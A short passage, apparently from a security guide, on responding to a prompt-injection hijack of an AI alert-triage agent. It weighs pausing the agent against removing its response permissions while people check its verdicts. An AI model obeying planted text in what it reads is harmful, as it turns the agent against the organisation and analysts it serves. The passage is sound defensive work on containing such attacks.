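Pausing an agent is more disruptive than disabling one analyst's account. If an agent handled 80% of a company's 3,000 daily alerts, pausing it would leave people with another 2,400 a day. The attacker could benefit from that backlog even if the hijacking achieved nothing. Letting the agent continue to triage without its response permissions would limit the disruption, provided a person checks its verdicts until the planted text is gone. The attacker can still send more text, just as a thief can try to steal another password.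 The agent should therefore get its response permissions back only after the organisation has changed what the agent can read or what it can do without approval.
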